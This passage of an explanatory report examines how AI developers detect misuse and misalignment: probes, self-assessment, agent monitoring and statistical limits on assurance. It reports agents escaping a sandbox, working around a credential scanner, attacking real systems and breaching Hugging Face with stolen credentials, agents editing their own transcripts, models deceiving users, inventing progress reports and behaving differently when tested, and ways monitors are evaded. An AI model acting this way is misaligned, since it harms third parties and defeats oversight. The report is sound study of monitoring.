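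Related evidence suggests that training can make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects and to make its written reasoning about them less clear. The model denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where one existed, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. After 700 further training steps, the model disclosed more defects and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining deception. Google saw the opposite result, probably because this training aimed to make the reasoning readable to a monitor rather than to win the monitor's approval. However, the shares caught before and after training cover different sets of cases, because the model deceived less often after training.

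A safer way to use a probe is to keep it out of training and use it to reject bad models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a probe flags 90% of the deceptive models and 1% of the honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, only about 1.1% of the rest will be deceptive. If the developer instead trains each flagged model until the probe stops flagging it, every model will pass, and the 90% detection rate will no longer apply. Rejection has a weaker version of the same problem, because a developer who changes the training recipe after every flag may gradually find one that produces deceptive models the probe misses.

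For now, the case against training on a probe is stronger when the probe is one of the few ways to detect the problem, because the training might work, but the developer would have lost the best way to check.

### Testing whether a fix holds

A convincing test needs new situations, including some that resemble the original cause. The model trained on insecure code should be asked ordinary questions in a code-like format, and the model that learned to cheat should be tested on long tasks as a coding agent as well as in chat. Developers should also run the tests on a version that never had the fault, because a small amount of misbehaviour may have been there from the start.

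The model may also recognise the new tests as tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, tried to train models not to pursue hidden goals. They found signs that the models recognised that they were being tested, which made it hard to tell whether the training had worked.

A fix should also survive later training, because developers keep updating their models. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of alignment training midway through a model's development often did not survive later stages. One useful measure is how quickly the fault comes back. If a repaired model relearns the fault from 50 bad examples and a model that never had it needs 2,000, the repair probably left most of the fault in place. This measure only works if the repair had a measurable effect. The orthogonal unlearning paper tested whether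 100 steps of further training would restore the hazardous knowledge, but the model's accuracy had fallen by little more than a point, so there was almost nothing to restore.

Finally, the correction must be checked with a detector that played no part in it. If developers used a monitor of written reasoning to choose the retraining data, they could check the result with a probe, or vice versa. Two probes trained on the same examples would be a poor choice, because a model that has learned to avoid one may avoid both. The detector must also be able to find the fault in the uncorrected model. Otherwise, its failure to find the fault in the corrected model would not be evidence that the correction worked. The Jacobian lens met this condition for the model that learned to cheat, finding signs of deception both before and after safety training.

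## What have these tools caught and missed in real use?

A company can investigate what its detectors flag in live traffic, but it doesn't know how much the detectors missed, whereas researchers running a laboratory test do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes fixed tests for known risks from monitoring of what models do during training and deployment. Monitoring has produced many striking cases but few reliable rates.

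### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described self-assessment, a method it had used since June to find misuse. After Claude answers a user, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, its priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, and explains the assessment in one sentence (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The user doesn't see any of this.

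The method adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, the increase is less than 2%.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall of true misuse. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624, its true recall could range from 62%, if it finds none of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, to 82%, if it finds all of them.

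The lower figure may be more realistic, because the two methods probably share some blind spots. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments by imitating examples from a more capable Claude model, so Claude may have learned that model's mistakes too.

The false-positive rate has a similar problem. If the stronger classifier is the standard, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so some apparent false alarms could be correct.

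More capable models are better at self-assessment. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and 凤凰网 reports that the models still caught these violations almost as often. This is an advantage over a probe that has learned only the categories in its training data. But a language model already knows a lot about fraud from pre-training, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would recognise a kind of harm nobody has written about.

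### Why Anthropic doesn't use the assessments to block answers

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to stop attacks in real time, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. One possible reason is that attackers can try another version of a message when the first is blocked. Another is that the assessment comes from the same model that the attacker has just manipulated.

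Anthropic therefore uses the assessments after a conversation ends. Each night, software groups the flags by customer, and the safety team reviews accounts with several high-risk flags in a day. Grouping helps because one flag is weak evidence. If the stronger classifier would flag 0.1% of all conversations, it would flag only about 7% of the ones that self-assessment flags. But if an innocent user has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%.

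False alarms aren't independent in practice, since a toxicology teacher might trigger the same one every day. A large business customer with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, so a simple count of flags would mostly find large customers. The priority scores and written explanations should help reviewers tell these accounts from criminal ones.

In one investigation, the assessments led Anthropic to more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from a single customer. The company reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment helped the company find a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate romance scams. These catches are important, but they also show how much can happen before a company notices. Claude may have refused some of the requests counted among the 100,000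 violations, so the number doesn't show how much harmful material it produced.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one), involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may work better, but criminals may also have had less access to the models or avoided detection. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common misuse is.

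### Finding misbehaviour through users' reactions

Misalignment in ordinary chats is harder to find, because the user often doesn't know that anything is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a black-box method that OpenAI tried on ChatGPT conversations. Language models searched for conversations in which the user became more upset or discouraged, then classified whether ChatGPT had caused this. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

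The judges found problems that a standard safety test might not have included. For instance, ChatGPT repeatedly promised a user that it was working in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented reports of its progress. Another user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and received one that deleted entire rows, with no warning or backup. The mistake became clear only when the user reported losing all their data.

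OpenAI compared three models as judges on a test set, and the more capable ones found more real problems with fewer false alarms. The set contained a larger share of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so a larger share of flags would probably be false alarms in live use.

A more basic limitation is that the search starts with unhappy users, so it can miss flattering but wrong answers that leave users satisfied. The method found one apparent scam partly by luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to write messages begging someone for a gift card, and the judge misclassified the distress in those messages as the user's own.

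### Monitoring a developer's own agents

AI companies also use their models as internal agents, which may have access to source code and computing clusters. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitored its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that a language model reviewed each agent's actions and written reasoning after the session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Because this kind of review happens after the session, it can lead to a repair but can't stop the agent during the session.

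In July, OpenAI reported that a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in ways its pre-deployment tests had not captured. thezvi quotes an example in which the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the task's standard instructions, which were to submit results to a public website, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. The task was part of a public competition, and six later record-breaking entries built on the results the model had posted, so OpenAI could no longer undo the disclosure.

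OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It then trained the model to remember instructions better and added monitoring that could pause a session and notify the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity and restored access.

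thezvi objects that the company had mostly got better at catching the model's attempts and had not removed its motivation to try. The replay can't answer this objection, because it measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not how often the model would attempt them in new situations.

By October, OpenAI had a layered system in which probes read the agent's activations, a language model reviewed suspicious activity, and an investigative agent looked into it further. An automated investigation and a human response followed. The system was meant to work quickly enough for people to intervene before an incident got worse.

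OpenAI checks the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. Recorded incidents are the easiest to score, but they include only behaviour somebody noticed, so the system could score well on them while catching little else. Audits of current traffic are more informative because they can find cases the monitors missed. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the July version with extensive access to OpenAI's code and staff. They found gaps, some of which OpenAI has since closed.

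The July cases are good evidence for monitoring but weak evidence for interpretability. In one of them, the model worked around a scanner that had blocked its use of a login credential, and it said so in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor reading only this text could have caught the workaround. To show that probes catch things that text monitoring misses, OpenAI would need cases that the probes flagged and a text reviewer, given the same session, did not.

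### Anthropic's agents on the open internet

Anthropic's models have attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, describes four such incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems.

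The models were running without the cyber safeguards that released products have, as is normal when a company measures what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. The fourth happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

Such incidents are hard to find partly because there are so many transcripts to search. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 4.8 million of the 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read. Investigators looking for something this rare need a much more specific sign, such as a connection to a system outside the test.

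Stan concludes that Claude believed what it had been told about the simulation. The transcripts can show that Claude received the statement and referred to a simulation, but neither fact proves that Claude believed the statement. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed, which is a reason to doubt Stan's conclusion.

The attacks are well established, but the models' reasons for them remain uncertain. Internal evidence could help explain them. For example, natural language autoencoder (NLA) readings from Mythos 5.1 suggested an unstated belief that the environment was fake. But even an accurate reading from Mythos 5.1 can't establish what Mythos 5 or Opus 4.6 believed in a different test.

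A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company says the cases it has identified so far had minimal impact.

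These actions can be hard to classify even with a complete record. An agent that submits a form without permission may have misunderstood its task, or it may have known it wasn't allowed to and continued anyway. The form is the same in both cases. Clearer instructions might prevent the misunderstanding, but a model that knowingly ignores restrictions needs different training.

### The breach of Hugging Face

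In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. The agents found a message board where they could cooperate, and tried to get the answers instead of solving the exercises. Some used stolen credentials and uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face.

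The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI's monitoring at the time was designed mainly for agents doing ordinary work inside the company. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that some evaluations had gone unmonitored.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but could examine only the activity from 7 to 13 July. An unreleased model was responsible for about 95% of that activity. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Probes and NLAs read a model's activations, and unless someone saves these at the time, reading them requires running the model again. METR therefore could not use either tool on this model. It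 based its conclusions about the agents' motives on what they did and wrote.

Those transcripts contained a lot of evidence, so a monitor that read the agents' reasoning as they worked would probably have had plenty to flag. METR found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to hide from people, though some tried to mislead the program they thought would grade them. One agent recognised in its reasoning that the activity was malicious and decided not to take part.

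METR later used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, at list prices, to read all the transcripts, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to summarise them. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent-sounding description, and the AI analyst failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and the second analyst suggested that the original analysis might have been too harsh. METR found no evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. Still, a monitor with a similar tendency to excuse other agents could miss bad behaviour even if it read every transcript.

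### Four kinds of failure

These incidents call for different remedies, depending on where detection failed:

| Failure | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was absent | Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off during the evaluations that reached the internet | Isolate the test properly and monitor it in another way |
| The tool did not cover the case | OpenAI's pre-deployment tests did not capture what its long-running model did in internal use | Test longer sessions and a wider range of behaviour |
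| The tool missed the case | Self-assessment does not flag 22% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags | Improve the detector or add a different one |
| The flag came without a timely response | OpenAI's March system reviewed agents only after their sessions had ended | Review sessions while they are running, with the power to pause them |

Even an accurate classifier also misses harmful chats when it isn't running, whether by accident or for convenience. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of the possible scale. If the filters had refused 0.05% of these chats, the rate Anthropic measured for its production system on ordinary traffic, they would have stopped about 66,500. This isn't an estimate of harm, because contractors' chats may be very different from ordinary traffic and many of those refusals could have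 been false alarms.

Better interpretability would help mainly with cases that a tool examines but misses, especially when the text looks harmless. It could also help people respond sooner if a probe flags a bad action before the agent completes it. It would help little when nobody switched on a safeguard or monitored an evaluation.

The outcome doesn't always show which failure occurred. The seven-month delay in finding the Opus 4.6 incident could mean that no monitor covered the evaluation, that one covered it but missed the attack, or that nobody followed up on a flag. To tell these apart, a company needs to record which detectors ran on each session, what scores they gave, and when a person first looked at the result.

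## How much assurance can these tools give?

Finding a problem is much easier than ruling one out. One transcript of a model breaking into a real company's servers shows that the model can do this, even if the search missed many others like it. To rule the behaviour out, a developer has to rely on a detector having found nothing, and the detector may have missed some instances. A clean result is still evidence, and a short calculation shows how much.

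### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer checks n independent cases and detects no bad behaviour. Let q be the true share of cases that are bad and r the recall of the whole process, including any human review. Each case then has probability qr of producing a detection, so the probability of no detections is (1 − qr)ⁿ.

The developer wants the highest q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. At 95% confidence, this is the q at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

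(1 − qr)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − qr) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When qr is small, ln(1 − qr) is very close to −qr, which gives:

q ≈ 3 / (nr)

If a detector with 50% recall flags none of 100,000 cases, the true rate of bad cases could still be as high as 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 60,000 bad cases.

| Cases checked | Recall | Highest compatible rate | Bad cases in a billion uses |
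|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 6 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 60 in 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 6 in 10,000,000 | 600 |

These are upper limits, so the true number could be zero. But lowering the limit takes many more clean cases. A developer whose detector has 50% recall would need six billion clean cases to show, with the same confidence, that a billion uses would produce at most one bad case on average. With a perfect detector, the developer would still need three billion.

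Whether a given limit is good enough depends on the harm. A company might accept 60,000 rude answers in a billion, but not 60,000 attempts to switch off its monitoring.

### When the calculation doesn't apply

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. If 100,000 test conversations are variations on 50 scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the developer has really checked only 50 cases. With 50% recall, the limit rises from 0.006% to about 12%.
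- The cases are a fair sample of real use.
- The developer knows the recall, and it is the same for the bad cases that will occur in real use.
- The model and its safeguards don't change after the test.

Attackers choose their prompts rather than sending a random sample. If one prompt in ten million gets past a classifier, a test with 100,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. Attackers can also reduce recall. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues drove a probe's recall to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. With a recall of zero, the formula gives no limit, however many cases the developer checks.

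A model that behaves differently in tests causes a similar problem. Henry, a blogger who builds activation probes, describes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model didn't misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it. Even with perfect recall, the formula would put the limit at 3%. But the model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from this suspicion, it usually misbehaved no more than 5% of the time, but up to 8–9% with some steering vectors. Steering with random vectors didn't have this effect.

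The steered rate isn't the true rate in real use either, but it shows that a limit calculated from those 100 scenarios would have been unsafe to apply elsewhere.

Even a fair sample can miss bad behaviour triggered by a rare cue. If the cue appears in one use in a million, a random sample of 100,000 uses would not include it about 90% of the time. In a billion uses, the cue would appear about 1,000 times. That is well within the formula's limit of 60,000, but it would still give the model far too many chances to do something catastrophic.

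### Recall for flaws that nobody has labelled

To measure recall, researchers need a list of bad cases that doesn't come from the detector itself. For known kinds of misuse, they can write the cases or collect them from red-teaming. They have no such list for a flaw that nobody has described, so they usually test on planted flaws instead. But AuditBench showed that success rates on planted flaws are a poor guide to success rates on natural ones.

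Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company reports that its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But it had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which it noticed only while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, which the first search would have missed even with perfect recall on the transcripts it covered.

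Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging, but four incidents are too few to estimate the search's recall precisely. A search with a recall of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence the recall could be anywhere above 47%. This range also assumes that the four are typical of the incidents Anthropic wanted to find. All of them came from evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search. Incidents of a different kind might be much harder to find.

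### Do more layers help?

If one detector isn't good enough, a developer can add others. Suppose each detector checks every case, any one of them can stop it, and each misses 10% of bad cases. If their failures are independent, two detectors together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and three miss 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of bad cases fool every detector for the same reason, and that failures on the remaining cases are independent. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but adding more of them soon stops helping:

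| Number of detectors | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

A developer who tested each detector separately would get 10% in both situations. Only testing the detectors on the same cases can show the difference, and those tests can't include a blind spot that nobody knows about. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless cases, independently of one another, the combination wrongly flags about 3%.

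The Hugging Face breach illustrates a weakness these tools may share. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched ways to edit their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful edits. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. A second monitor reading the same transcript could not recover what an agent had removed.

A probe would be more useful there because it reads activations instead of the transcript. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as arguing that interpretability can miss many things and still add value if it provides some signal and is "de-correlated" from the other layers. This is a good argument for combining different kinds of evidence, but tools with different inputs can still fail on the same cases. If the same language model labelled the training data for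 a probe and a text classifier, both may have learned its mistakes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried to combine such evidence into an overall judgement. It argued that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was "very unlikely" to exist without the company knowing. It based this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It judged that each of these made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

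The four reasons together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them does alone, but only if they aren't all wrong together, which they could be. For example, if models behave well because they recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones would be too reassuring.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

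A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its motives. But this assurance stops holding as models become more capable, and it provides no evidence that interpretability or monitoring works. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In the terms used above, nobody knew the assessment's recall. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

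Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

METR had reached a similar verdict about a different risk, that AI could automate research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. It relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by November it thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, though it still agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

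A reviewer can consistently agree that a risk is low while rejecting the argument for it, because they may have other reasons for the conclusion. But readers may not be able to check METR's reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

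Anthropic's own confidence has fallen too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological misuse after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Recall tests can't reveal such a gap because they only measure how well a classifier works while it is running.

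### Why filters don't protect downloadable models

So far, this section has assumed that the developer controls the computer the model runs on. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. A provider's classifier is a separate program that runs on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the model doesn't have to use it. The provider also can't read that person's conversations, ban their account or fix a jailbreak that they find.

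Including a classifier or probe with the download helps honest users, such as a company that wants to stop its customers from misusing the model. Reflection AI's published instructions for running its cyber probe help in this way. But an attacker can delete the extra code, and a licence that requires the safeguard has little effect on someone already planning a crime.

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be in the weights to remain after download, and an attacker can change the weights. People have already altered models to remove their refusals, and further training can restore knowledge that unlearning appeared to erase. The developer can't withdraw downloaded copies, so an assurance about the model has to cover what someone could turn it into as well as how it behaves at release.

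This also limits what filters on closed models can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and that an open-weight model is good enough for 600 of them. Even a perfect filter on every closed model would deny help to only 400. A filter therefore protects most when the closed model can do something dangerous that open ones can't. AISI found that leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so this advantage may not last long.

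Open weights do have one advantage for safety, which is that outsiders can inspect the activations and check a developer's claims about them. Henry points out that this takes a lot of computing power for a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's activations, so Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. These might reveal that an input is suspicious, but they can't show what the closed model intended.

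### Full understanding or partial tools?

The 3/(nr) limit applies to any method that works by checking cases and finding nothing. Full understanding of a model could provide a different kind of assurance. If researchers knew every mechanism that could produce deception and could show that a model had none of them, they wouldn't need to check six billion cases.

This possibility is a large part of the appeal of the ambitious approach to interpretability. Amodei argued in 2025 that developers struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour because they can't see the mechanisms behind it. He wrote that they can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but that looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that within 5–10 years it would be a reliable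 way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

The 2027 goal of detecting most problems is weaker than ruling problems out, because a method that meets it can still miss a serious one. Even so, it is ambitious, and the published evidence from late 2026 doesn't show that the field is close to it. In the blind audit of a hidden motive, for example, agents without the training data usually failed even with natural language autoencoders. Amodei's best reply is that partial progress helps, because each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. A method that falls short of the 2027 goal could still meet the longer-term one.

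Google DeepMind's team concluded in December 2025 that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. In their post announcing the change, Nanda and colleagues gave several technical reasons:

- Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Networks can compensate when researchers remove a component.
- Agents use tools and produce long chains of text, so there is much more to explain than a single answer.

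The team now starts with the simplest method that might work and measures progress on a "proxy task", a practical test that stands in for the real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers subtracted a vector made from a single pair of prompts. This worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, and the researchers didn't need to understand how the model recognised tests.

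In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda added that those autoencoders are still good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, though simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope for partial tools as "picking up 90% of the concepts [the model] is using 90% of the time", with other techniques filling the gaps.

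One objection is that this approach may discourage discoveries whose uses nobody can predict. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to foresee the practical effects of their theories, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues call the ambitious work one bet among several and don't ask everyone to stop it, but they want its supporters to show results on real tasks. Such a task can test understanding. For example, researchers could try to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone.

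*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a related objection, that research on internals takes extra work but has to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The research that scores best then survives, whether or not it explains anything. This is a real risk if the only tasks are ones black-box methods already do well, but much less of one if the tasks require information that isn't in the model's written output.

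Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year after DeepMind's did. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey gives priority to detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises, but it now describes models' cognition at several levels of detail instead of mainly trying to explain the whole network by breaking it into parts.

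Some critics doubt that even the partial tools are worth the effort. One long-time sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a published list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on the DeepMind post. Critics can point to AuditBench, where prompts written by a helper model beat every white-box tool overall, to the weak results for sparse autoencoders as detectors, and to the Hugging Face breach. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. On that account, the company needed to switch on a text monitor rather than understand the model better.

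The best reply is that text monitors may not keep working this well. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who wait to build an alternative until written reasoning is no longer useful may build it too late. The Sonnet 4.5 case also shows that working with internals can reveal behaviour that an ordinary test missed.

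That reply justifies research on internals, but it doesn't provide the proof critics demand. They are right to ask for comparisons in which a black-box method gets the same time, computing power and quality of investigator. Probes that need little computing power already meet a version of this standard for misuse, where Anthropic's probe and text classifier caught more attacks together than either did alone. The evidence is much thinner for hidden motives, where it mostly shows that the partial tools can help investigators decide where to look.
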